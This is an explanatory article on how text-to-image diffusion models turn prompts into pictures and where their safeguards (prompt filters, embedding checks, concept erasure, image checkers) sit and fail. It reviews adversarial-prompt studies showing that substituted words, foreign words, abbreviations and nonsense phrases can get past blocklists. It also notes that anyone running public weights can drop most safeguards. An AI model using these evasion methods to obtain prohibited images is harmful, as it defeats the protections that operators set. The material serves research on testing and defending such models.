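# Where text-to-image diffusion models fail: tokeniser, text encoder and denoiser

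## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safeguards act

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a typed description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. The most studied example is Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022 with its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) free to download. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put its users at more than 10 million within two months, and most of the attacks and defences they surveyed were tested on it.

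A tokeniser splits the prompt into numbered pieces, and a text encoder turns those pieces into vectors (lists of numbers). The denoiser then removes the noise in steps, using the vectors at each one.

People who run or publish text-to-image models usually want to prevent some kinds of image, especially sexual or violent ones, and any measure meant to do this is a safeguard. A safeguard can fail when a filter passes a prompt and the model then draws something prohibited. If an operator bans clocks, for example, a filter will stop "a clock on a wall" but may well pass "a white dial with twelve numerals and two hands", which also produces a clock. Anyone reading that second prompt would picture a clock too, but in harder cases the words suggest nothing prohibited to a human reader. Whether a safeguard fails in this way depends on what it inspects and on everything that happens to the prompt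 afterwards.

### From typed words to a text embedding

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* traces the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through the code of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tokeniser converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408. A token can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a special marker; "puppy" is a single token, number 6829. The tokeniser adds a start token and an end token to the prompt's five, making seven. The text encoder always takes exactly 77 positions, so 70 padding tokens fill the rest. If a prompt is too long, the tokeniser cuts off the excess.

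So far 6829 is only an index. The text encoder first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's position. The sums then go through a transformer, a network that combines information from different positions. In this encoder, each position can receive information only from earlier ones. The output is the text embedding, which *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides into a part for the words and a part for the padding. It has the same shape as the input, 77 vectors of 768 numbers in version 1.x (1,024 numbers in version 2.x, which has a different encoder), but the vector at the "puppy" position now also reflects "a picture of a". The denoiser gets all its information about the prompt from this embedding, which contains 59,136 numbers in version 1.x.

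Nobody built this encoder for drawing. It comes from CLIP, a system that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI to match pictures with captions. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks side by side, one for images and one for text, each of which boils its input down to a single vector. A training batch held 32,768 pairs. That allows about 1.07 billion ways of putting a picture with a text, of which 32,768 are right. Training pushed up the cosine similarity of the right pairings (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and pushed it down for all the others, hence the name contrastive training. For picture i the loss is

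−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i and text j, and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. The same loss applies a second time with the roles of picture and text exchanged.

This training has consequences for everything downstream. A text vector passes the test if it picks out its own picture from the other 32,767 in the batch, and for that it need not record everything in the sentence. The test also involved only one vector per caption, the one at the end token, whereas Stable Diffusion makes use of all 77. (Radford and colleagues give the vocabulary as 49,152 tokens and the length as 76; the encoder in Stable Diffusion has 49,408 and 77.)

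### From noise to a picture

The picture begins as random numbers in a compressed version of the image, called the latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, which is the basis of Stable Diffusion and runs the whole process in the latent instead of in pixels. One half of an autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent, and the other half, the decoder, turns a latent back into a picture. For a 512 × 512 image in three colour channels, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The aim was to reduce computation, as the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train.

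To train the denoiser, developers take a captioned picture, compress it to a latent z₀ and mix in Gaussian noise ε. In the notation of Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, slightly simplified, the mixture at step t is

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At small t the latent is almost clean, and at the largest t it is almost pure noise. The denoiser, written ε_θ, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text embedding c, and has to predict the noise. Its training minimises

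L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

which is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures, captions, steps and draws of noise. No term in this objective checks whether a picture matches its caption. The denoiser learns to use captions only because they help it to guess the noise: when a latent is so noisy that hardly any shape shows, it helps to know that there is a puppy in there somewhere.

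Generation works in reverse. The program fills a 64 × 64 × 4 block with random numbers, has the denoiser predict the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats. The Calvin notebook uses 30 steps for its main example, and Yi and colleagues use 50. The decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture, ideally of a puppy. A number called the seed fixes the random start, so the same prompt gives the same picture with the same seed and a different picture with another seed. Anyone who approves a prompt during screening is therefore approving every picture it can produce, from any random start.

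The text gets into the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. In version 1.x the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several resolutions, and these layers recur throughout it. Each one computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

with Q = φ(zₜ)W_Q, K = cW_K and V = cW_V.

Here φ(zₜ) is the denoiser's current internal description of the latent, with one row for each image position, and c is the text embedding, with 77 rows. The three W's are learned matrices, and d is the length of a row of Q. The queries Q come from the latent, and the keys K and values V come from the text. Each image position's query yields a score with each of the 77 keys. The softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to compute a weighted average of the 77 value vectors for that position. At the latent's full resolution this happens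 at 4,096 positions, each with its own weights, so a patch where an ear is forming can give "puppy" more weight than a patch of background does. The text enters this U-Net only through W_K and W_V, so methods for editing the model often change these two matrices.

Left at that, the pictures follow their prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found the remedy that Stable Diffusion uses by default. They had one network learn to predict noise both with and without a description of the picture, simply by blanking out the description at random during training. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by the research group that developed the model, versions 1.3 and 1.4 trained with 10 per cent of the text dropped in this way. At each generation step the denoiser then runs twice, once with the text embedding c and once with ∅, the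 embedding of an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅) ]

The strength s is 7.5 in the card's example code. Each prediction consists of 16,384 numbers; take one of them, and suppose it is 0.20 without the text and 0.26 with it. The text made a difference of 0.06. Guidance multiplies the difference by 7.5, which gives 0.45, and adds it to 0.20, for a result of 0.65. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a w that is one less than s. Their version, 7.5 × 0.26 − 6.5 × 0.20, also comes to 0.65.)

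The result lies far outside the range between the two predictions. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but makes the whole collection less varied. For safeguards, it matters more that guidance amplifies everything the embedding contributes, including any unwanted concept. If a trace of such a concept shifts a prediction by 0.01, the guided prediction shifts by 0.075.

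CompVis trained only the denoiser during Stable Diffusion's own training. The tokeniser is a fixed program, the autoencoder had already been trained, and the CLIP text encoder was used as it was and kept frozen. The denoiser was therefore trained on text vectors that nobody had adjusted for it. In the text-to-image model of their original paper, Rombach and colleagues instead trained the text encoder and the denoiser together.

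The later models Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add T5, a larger encoder trained only on text, to CLIP, while FLUX.2 uses a full language model. In all three, developers still pretrain the text encoder separately and freeze it, as Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*.

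### Where the safeguards sit

CompVis states in its model card that the training data contain adult material and that the model "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". It also reports that training took 150,000 hours on A100 processors, so most people cannot retrain the model on cleaner data. They can instead add safeguards around the finished model or edit the model itself.

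| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it inspects or changes | Does it stay when others run the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Before the tokeniser | Inspects the typed words | No |
| Embedding check | Between text encoder and denoiser | Inspects the text embedding, and may correct it | No |
| Edited text encoder | In the text encoder | Changes which vectors a prompt produces | Yes, unless the user puts the original back |
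| Edited denoiser | In the denoiser's weights | Changes which noise the denoiser predicts for given vectors | Yes |
| Altered guidance | At every denoising step | Changes how the program combines the predictions | No |
| Image checker | After the decoder | Inspects the finished picture | No |

A prompt filter, which can be a list of words or a trained classifier, checks the text before it is converted into vectors. An embedding check comes one stage later. In the method of *CGCE* (classifier-guided concept erasure, 2025), a classifier takes the embedding of the prompt and the embedding of a concept to avoid, and estimates whether the first contains the second. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the method uses the classifier to find a direction in which to shift the prompt embedding until the concept is gone, with the largest shifts at the tokens closest to the concept. Otherwise,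 the embedding goes to the image model unchanged. An embedding check can catch prompts that a word list misses, because different wordings of the same idea may have similar vectors. However, it checks only the vectors, not the image the denoiser will produce from them.

Developers can also edit the model itself so that it no longer produces a chosen concept on request, which is called concept erasure. The edited model does not check whether a prompt is allowed. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to edit a denoiser: further training, most often of the attention layers or a small add-on, or direct calculation of new attention weights. AdvUnlearn, which the paper also covers, retrains the text encoder instead. After this kind of edit, the denoiser can still draw the concept if it receives suitable vectors.

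Altered guidance leaves all weights unchanged and adds a term to the formula above. In Safe Latent Diffusion, the best-known example, the denoiser makes a third prediction, for a text that names the unwanted concepts, and the method steers the picture away from it. An image checker examines the finished picture, which none of the other five safeguards do. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker compares the picture only with a fixed set of concepts in CLIP's vector space, according to DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*.

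Zheng and colleagues classify safeguards by whether they still work once the model's weights are public. Anyone who runs the model at home can leave out the filter, the embedding check, the extra guidance term and the image checker, so only edits to the weights remain. They count an edited text encoder as durable, which seems generous for Stable Diffusion 1.x, because anyone can download the original encoder and put it back. They also assume that the attacker does not retrain the model, since retraining can bring an erased concept back. The problem is large. In a count they cite of 40.6 million images, most likely all from the sharing site Civitai, the share flagged as unsuitable for work rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024.

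A company that keeps its model weights private has more choice about where to place safeguards, and tends to check both the prompt and the picture. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, OpenAI described classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, followed by a reasoning model that monitors both the inputs and the generated picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, builds on the same foundations. To get a prohibited picture from such a service, a user needs a prompt that looks harmless, and the picture must also pass a separate check. When a user runs an edited model on a home computer, the prompt can be as explicit as they like, and the edit is the only obstacle.

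Safeguards can therefore fail in different ways depending on where they act. A prompt filter checks only the text, so when it approves a prompt, it is in effect predicting what the encoder and denoiser will produce from that text and a random start. An embedding check has less to predict because the encoder has already run. An image checker has nothing to predict because it examines the finished picture, so if it passes a prohibited one, it has misclassified that picture.

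### Adversarial prompts and how researchers score them

An adversarial prompt is one chosen to make the model produce content that one would not expect given the prompt's wording or the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which seek any departure from the wording, from targeted attacks, which seek particular content that safeguards should prevent. In one untargeted attack in their survey, adding five random characters to an ordinary prompt changed the image substantially. Untargeted attacks also matter for safety, because they show how weakly the image can depend on the wording.

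The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that yield the targeted content. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same rules for what counts as an attempt and who or what judges the picture. The judge is often a classifier, which makes errors of its own. Suppose a prompt yields the targeted content from one random start in five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if an attempt is one picture, but 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, if an attempt is five pictures and only one has to succeed.

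A low success rate is also easy to get by ruining the model. One that draws nothing but grey squares would score zero. Researchers who test an edited model therefore also measure what the edit did to harmless pictures, and the customary measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those vectors for a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones:

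FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Rombach and colleagues reported 23.31 for their text-to-image model on a standard set of captions, and 12.63 for the same model with guidance at a strength of 1.5. The FID describes whole collections, not the quality of individual pictures, and it doesn't take the prompts into account.

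The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity that CLIP assigns to an image and a text, and papers often multiply it by 100. Spingarn and colleagues still report both this score and the previous measure in 2026, alongside the judgements of a model that compares pictures directly. The CLIP score has a built-in weakness with Stable Diffusion 1.x, because the model that computes it belongs to the same family as the text encoder being tested and may be the same encoder. According to the CompVis model card, Stable Diffusion does badly on prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". If CLIP's text vector for that sentence hardly changes when the colours are swapped, the denoiser may paint the cube the wrong colour, and the CLIP score will barely reflect the mistake.

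## What it means to say that one stage failed

When Stable Diffusion gives a cube the wrong colour, the cause could be the text encoder, the denoiser or the way the two work together. Papers often attribute such failures to one stage, based on three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse.

The weakest evidence that a stage failed is a sign, meaning a measurement at that stage that differs between pictures that fail and pictures that succeed. This is only a correlation, and the stage may be passing on an earlier mistake. An intervention is stronger evidence. Researchers keep the prompt and seed fixed, change one stage's output, and check whether the picture changes. If it does, that stage can influence the outcome, although other stages may too. A repair is a change to one stage that prevents the failure, including on prompts that weren't used to design it, without altering pictures that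 didn't have the failure.

### One word, three places

Given the prompt "a bat and a baseball fly through the air", Stable Diffusion may draw both the animal and a baseball bat. The error appears in the denoiser's output, but White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, intervened one stage earlier, in the text embedding. They wrote sentences in which "bat" was ambiguous ("a bat in a box") or fairly clear ("a vampire bat in a cave", "a baseball bat in a locker") and compared CLIP's vectors for the word to estimate a direction for each meaning. They then took the vector from an ambiguous prompt, removed its components along both directions, and added back only the component for the meaning they wanted. With the edited vector, the unchanged denoiser drew the chosen meaning much more often.

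White and Cotterell give a reason to hesitate before blaming the text encoder for this. A translation program may also hold a mixed vector for "bat", but it has to output one French word or another, which fixes the meaning. A denoiser only predicts noise, and nothing forces it to pick one meaning. When they fed it the average of the embeddings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", 41.5 per cent of the pictures contained both things, though they reported only pairs for which this was known to happen. A picture showing both kinds of bat therefore requires a mixed vector and a denoiser that draws mixtures.

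A repair can be made outside the stage that failed. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, used a language model to expand ambiguous one-word prompts before they reached the tokeniser. In one image model, the share of pictures in which people found two meanings fell only from 5.54 to 5.03 per cent. The method worked better with Russian words that become ambiguous when translated into English, where the share of pictures with the wrong meaning fell from 50 to 22 per cent. The tokeniser had not failed in any of these cases. Expanding the prompt gives the encoder more context.

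The random start also makes it harder to attribute a failure to one stage. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) counted how often pictures contained every requested object. For prompts with four objects, 27 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, as did 31 per cent of those from version 2. For 80 per cent of the prompts, though, at least one of 11 seeds gave a complete picture. In many cases, then, the same text embedding led to success from one seed and failure from another, so trying a new seed is a good remedy even though it doesn't fix any of the stages.

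### Why a working repair does not locate the fault

An edit that cures a failure may be in a different place from where the failure arose. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied language models using causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores one internal part at a time to find out which part brings back the right output. They traced 652 facts and then tried to overwrite each one at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent, so knowing where tracing located a fact was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work.

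In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for the best possible edit to 16 attention heads (small units inside the attention layers) that seemed to encode truthfulness. The edit worked about as well as adjusting the whole model. But when they repeated the search with 16 heads picked at random, those edits often worked just as well.

This carries over from language models to image models only by analogy, but work on image models gives some reason to expect the same. When a prompt leaves something open, such as the colour in "a pack of roses", *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) changes what the model draws by editing the key and value matrices of the denoiser's cross-attention. *ReFACT* (2023) makes similar corrections in the text encoder. Because an edit to either stage can work, a successful edit does not tell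 us which stage was responsible for the original colour.

*Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (Wu and Summa, 2026), a small recent study, offers a more direct test on image models. It compared where signs of trouble are easiest to detect with where a change helps most. In the denoisers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, the signs were clearest in the deep blocks of the network's first half, which shrinks the latent. Boosting selected blocks improved colours most in the second half, which enlarges it again. In a separate comparison, adjusting the text embedding made it fit its target better, whereas intervening in cross-attention raised the rate of correct colours by 0.027. That comparison used six prompts and the gain was slight, so it only hints that the best places to look and to act differ.

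### A study that found weaknesses at every stage

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (January 2024), Zhang, Wang and Liu tried to explain why harmless-looking prompts can produce pictures of something other than what they describe. They reported weaknesses in what they call the input space, in the text encoder and in the denoiser. Their numbers are good, but all three explanations rest on indirect evidence.

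The experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 100 short sentences that ChatGPT wrote to a template, each describing an object doing something somewhere, such as an orange rolling off a kitchen counter. Each sentence was paired with each of ten target objects, including a rooster, a pizza and a tractor, to give 1,000 pairs. The aim was to alter the sentence so that the model would draw the target, without using words related to it. One version replaced words other than nouns, and the other added five words at the end. A program searched CLIP's vocabulary for words that moved CLIP's vector for the prompt towards its vectors for pictures of the target. The model then made ten pictures for every altered prompt, and a CLIP classifier was used to identify what they showed.

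The target appeared in at least one of the ten pictures for 44.8 per cent of the pairs with substituted words, 35.1 per cent with added words and 0.3 per cent with the original sentences. Two earlier search methods reached at most 4.8 per cent under the same restrictions.

Those rates are for ten attempts. In single pictures, the target appeared only 25.7 per cent of the time with substituted words and 17.9 per cent with added ones. If every pair with substituted words had had the same 25.7 per cent chance in each picture, about 95 per cent of them would have had at least one success in ten pictures. The actual figure was less than half of that, because the successes were concentrated in some of the pairs. The target never appeared for more than half of the pairs, and for the rest it appeared in nearly six pictures out of ten on average. Success therefore depended on the altered prompt as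 well as the seed.

Style targets were harder to score. The original sentences already produced the target style, such as watercolour or animation, in at least one of ten pictures for 17.5 per cent of the pairs. Substituting words raised this to only 29.8 per cent when the search also had to preserve the original object. Without that condition the rate was 54.5 per cent, but the original object appeared in 68 per cent of pictures instead of 86 per cent.

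Altering the prompt is an intervention, and the jump from 0.3 to 44.8 per cent leaves no real doubt that the new words caused the new pictures. But it doesn't show which stage failed, because changing the words changes the tokens, the vectors, the attention maps and everything else downstream. To separate the stages, Zhang, Wang and Liu relied on three observations about the prompts their search had found.

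### Words that carry the target

When the obvious words were banned, the search found others that produced the same target. "Pollo", Spanish for chicken, helped to produce roosters. "Pizz" worked as an abbreviation of pizza, "deere" recalls a well-known tractor maker, and "spitfire" can mean a fighter aircraft or a breather of fire. Zhang, Wang and Liu conclude that foreign words, abbreviations and indirect associations can all produce a target despite a restriction on vocabulary.

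This is a convincing list of what can happen, but it doesn't include a count of how many successes belonged to each type. The observation is about how CLIP encodes the meaning of the words, not about the tokeniser, and nobody varied how the tokeniser split them.

The model may also not have failed at all. The restriction barred only the ten words nearest to each target in Word2Vec, an older model that places words with similar uses close together. It allowed "pepperoni", and a picture of a pizza is a reasonable response to a prompt containing that word. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) treats an attack as invalid if the added words change the meaning of the prompt and the picture follows the new meaning. By that standard, much of the 44.8 per cent may reflect the limits of a ten-word blocklist more than faults in Stable Diffusion. These cases are still failures for anyone who relies on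 such a blocklist, but they are failures of the filter. The model is more clearly at fault when the object in the original sentence disappears, as in the opening example of Zhang, Wang and Liu, where a rooster replaced it.

They also compared kinds of words. Replacing only prepositions succeeded for 7.3 per cent of the pairs, replacing only adjectives and adverbs for 8.3 per cent, and replacing only verbs for 14.7 per cent. They infer that verbs have a pivotal role in a prompt's meaning, but the higher rate may simply reflect the number of words replaced. The template's verb phrase often has two words, as in "is rolling", which gives the search two places to fill. Adding two words at the end of a sentence succeeded at almost the same rate, for 14.6 per cent of the pairs.

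### Prompts that CLIP assigns to the target

The second observation concerns the text encoder. Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP to classify the text of each altered prompt and selected the prompts it assigned to the target. These succeeded far more often than altered prompts in general. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of ten pictures showed the target.

| Words added | All altered prompts | Those that CLIP assigns to the target |
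|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 74.3% |
| Average | 21.8% | 66.9% |

The left-hand column includes the prompts on the right, so the contrast with the remaining prompts must be sharper than the table suggests. The paper does not give the group sizes, so the exact difference cannot be calculated, but the percentages set some limits. With one added word, 60 per cent of the CLIP-consistent prompts succeeded but only 4.8 per cent of all prompts did, so the CLIP-consistent ones can have made up at most 8 per cent of the total. With five added words, the limit is 47 per cent. The most useful missing figure is how often prompts succeeded when CLIP did *not* assign them to the target, because CLIP's classification of the text would have given no warning of those failures.

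The experiment also relies too much on CLIP, using it to guide the search, pick out the favoured group and judge the pictures. This worsens the circularity that weakens the CLIP score, because if CLIP wrongly links a word to roosters, both the prompt and the picture may pass. *SelfEval* (2023) raises a related worry that pictures from a model with a particular CLIP encoder may carry traces that earn them higher scores from the same CLIP.

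How reliably CLIP scores pictures depends on the task. *GenEval* (2023) found that CLIP-based scores agreed with human raters on 80 per cent of pictures, an object detector agreed with them on 83 per cent, and the raters agreed with one another on 88 per cent. But for double meanings, Kaskov and colleagues found almost no correlation between CLIP scores and human judgement. Recognising a tractor or a panda is closer to the first, easier task. The classifier also found the target in only 0.1 per cent of pictures from the original sentences, so it was not applying the label indiscriminately. The link between how CLIP interprets a prompt and the resulting picture is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

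Even taken at face value, the link is weak, because a third of the prompts that CLIP assigned to the target failed to produce it in any of ten pictures. One likely reason is that CLIP classifies a text by a single summary vector, at the end token, whereas the denoiser reads all 77 vectors. Another is that such a classifier picks the best label from a list, so a prompt can be nearer to "pizza" than to any other label and still be mostly about a cannon.

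A subtler problem is that the choice of prompts makes a study like this likely to find that the text encoder matters. The search optimised CLIP's summary vector and used the denoiser only to make reference pictures of the target. Every altered prompt in the study therefore came from a search for failures that can be predicted from CLIP's vectors. If a prompt's vector looked normal but the denoiser still produced a pizza, the search would have found that prompt only by accident. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often failures start after the text encoder.

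An intervention much like the one for "bat" would be to take an altered prompt that yields roosters, remove the part of its embedding that points towards roosters, and check whether the images still show them. Zhang, Wang and Liu did not try this.

### The first attention map

One can display a token's cross-attention weights across the latent as a map. For their third observation, Zhang, Wang and Liu looked at the map from the first block of the denoiser at the first step, when the latent is still pure noise. They inspected by eye the maps for all the successful prompts with one added word, and could already recognise the target in 83.6 per cent of them.

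The paper gives no such figure for the prompts that failed, so we cannot tell from the 83.6 per cent whether the map predicts success. With one added word, 4.8 per cent of the pairs succeeded, or 48 in 1,000. Suppose the target was recognisable in 83.6 per cent of those, or about 40. If it was also recognisable in 1 per cent of the failures, that adds about 10 cases, and a prompt with a recognisable target would have an 80 per cent chance of success. If it was recognisable in 20 per cent of the failures, that adds about 190, and the chance drops to 17 per cent.

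This problem also arises in practice. Betti and colleagues trained a network to predict, partly from attention maps, whether a picture would contain every requested object. At step 5 of 50, it correctly identified 90 per cent of the pictures that turned out complete, but it also wrongly predicted that half of the incomplete ones would be complete. At step 25, it still made that error for 23 per cent of the incomplete pictures.

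Inspecting the maps by eye is open to bias, because a vague outline looks more like a rooster to someone who knows the finished picture shows one. Zhang, Wang and Liu do not mention hiding the finished pictures from whoever judged the maps.

Later work with automatic measurements has found little information in attention maps at the first step, and much more soon afterwards. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a picture's quality score from its attention maps, and tested them on 5,000 new prompts. They report how well the predictions separated good pictures from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For SDXL, maps from step 1 of 25 scored 0.53, and maps from step 5 scored 0.86. For FLUX.1 the figures were 0.62 and 0.88. Predictions from the first map still correlated moderately with the final quality scores (0.49 for SDXL). *D-Fusion*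 (2025) likewise describes early maps as too unformed to show accurately where objects will be. These findings make it unlikely that the first map generally determines the outcome. They don't refute the earlier observation, because Cui and colleagues used other models and predicted overall quality rather than whether a rooster was recognisable.

Interventions also provide some evidence that changes after the first attention map can still alter the picture. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) compares several methods that adjust the denoising process to stop objects from going missing. With the same seed, all of them start from identical attention maps, but the maps then diverge, and so do the pictures. For example, a plate is missing from some methods' pictures but appears in another's.

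Even if the first map did show the target in most successes and in few failures, that would be a poor reason to blame the denoiser. At that point the denoiser has only random numbers and the text embedding to work with. If the encoder has already turned "pollo" into something close to "chicken", a working denoiser should produce the outline of a bird.

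## The tokeniser: what survives of the typed text

The tokeniser is the only stage simple enough for a person to work through by hand. It applies a fixed list of rules, so the same text always produces the same tokens. Following those rules shows exactly which parts of a prompt are lost before any neural network runs, and which are kept but split in odd places.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

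CLIP's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation programs. Those programs typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a workaround, such as a separate dictionary, for any word outside it.

The method starts with single characters and an end-of-word marker, written here as "·". It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The paper's toy example uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Five pairs initially occur twice (l-o, o-w, w-e, e-r and r-·), and the example joins r and · first. The next three merges produce "lo", "low" and "er·". The four merges increase the vocabulary from 11 symbols to 15.

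To split a word, the program breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. "Lower" was not among the four words, but it comes out neatly:

l o w e r · → l o w e r· → lo w e r· → low e r· → low er·

The two pieces look like a stem and an ending, but the program has no grammar and only counted pairs. If someone types "lowre" instead, the r is no longer at the end of the word, so two of the merges don't apply and the word splits into four pieces: low, r, e and ·.

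Real text involves many more merges; Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 for one of their vocabularies. By then, common words have become single symbols, while rare words remain in pieces.

### What CLIP's version discards

CLIP's tokeniser starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. According to the documentation of Towhee, a software library that includes this code, decent coverage of a very large body of text would take about 5,000 different characters, which is a large part of a normal vocabulary. A byte has only 256 possible values, and every text consists of bytes. The tokeniser can therefore spell out any input, including misspellings and emoji, and needs no token for unknown words. CLIP's *tokenizer config* file sets both the unknown-word token and the padding token to the end token.

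Splitting a word into pieces loses no information, since the pieces in order still spell the word. Information is lost in two other steps. One is the conversion to lower case, which gives "Turkey" and "turkey" the same tokens. Context usually makes up for this, except in a one-word prompt, where there is no context.

The other loss is truncation. The start and end tokens occupy two of the 77 positions, which leaves 75 for the prompt. A rare word often takes several tokens, so a text full of rare words reaches the limit sooner. *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) measured the effect on 44,314 captions from medical articles. The captions averaged about 35 tokens, but about 13 per cent were too long and lost their endings. Some programs for running Stable Diffusion avoid the loss by dividing a long prompt into chunks of 75 tokens, as the code in *prompt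 parser* does. Where a program does cut the text, no later stage can recover what is missing, so if a long description of a garden ends with "as a woodcut", the model may never receive those words.

A prompt filter that reads the whole text may base its decision on words that the image model never receives. Even CLIP-type models can differ in their tokenisers (the one in *Less is More* (2023) has 30,522 entries), and a filter and a generator with different tokenisers receive different inputs.

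CLIP also makes poor use of text well before the limit. *Long-CLIP* (2024) tested how often CLIP found the right picture for a caption as the caption grew longer. Beyond 20 tokens the success rate rose only slowly, and the paper puts CLIP's effective length at 20 tokens or fewer. The paper's own retrained model kept improving with longer captions, so the later words contained useful information. The tokeniser had passed those words on, but the original encoder made little use of them. The test covers only CLIP's summary vector.

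### Pieces without meanings

According to the documentation of *instant_clip_tokenizer*, a program that reproduces CLIP's tokeniser, "Hi there" becomes 49406, 1883, 997, 49407. The first and last numbers are the start and end tokens, and the middle two represent the text. These numbers are only indices, so tokens 1883 and 1884 need not have anything in common. Because the tokeniser assigns no meaning to the text, misinterpretation of a prompt can't occur at this stage.

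*The Market in the Model* (2026) also distinguishes the tokeniser, which defines what can enter the system, from the encoder, which determines what the tokens represent. But it overstates the tokeniser's effect when it claims that words lose their specificity once they are broken up. Whether they do depends on what the next network has learned to do with the pieces. Sennrich and colleagues tested English-to-German translation of rare words, using a score that rewards right words and penalises wrong ones. Their best single vocabulary of pieces scored 41.8 per cent, compared with 36.8 for whole words with a back-up dictionary. On words that never occurred in training, however, the dictionary system scored higher, at 36.8 against 33.6.

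A typo can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives examples from a language model's tokeniser, not CLIP's, in which "development" is a single token. Without its "p", the word becomes "de", "vel", "oment". With a stray "f", it becomes "dev", "elf", "op", "ment". The "elf" is an accident of spelling, and in a vocabulary with end-of-word markers, such as CLIP's, an "elf" in the middle of a word is a different token from the word "elf".

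A split like this gives the encoder three vectors to start from instead of one, and they may have little to do with the original word. It also moves every later word two places along, so each receives a different position vector. The missing "p", which a person would hardly notice, therefore changes the encoder's input from that word to the end of the prompt.

### Invented words that produce definite pictures

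In the study by Zhang, Wang and Liu, the real word "pollo" got round a ban on obvious words for roosters. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that nonsense phrases could also produce particular subjects. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an image model that also relies on CLIP, drew birds when they typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Another nonsense phrase produced insects in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis suspected that CLIP's vector for the first phrase lay close to its vector for "bird", but they could use the model only through OpenAI's service and did not test this.

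In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) suggests that the tokeniser might be part of the explanation. According to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, "apoploe" may split into apo, plo and e. Millière points out that the nonsense phrase may share its first tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. If those tokens appeared mainly with pictures of birds in CLIP's training captions, they could suggest birds even in a made-up word.

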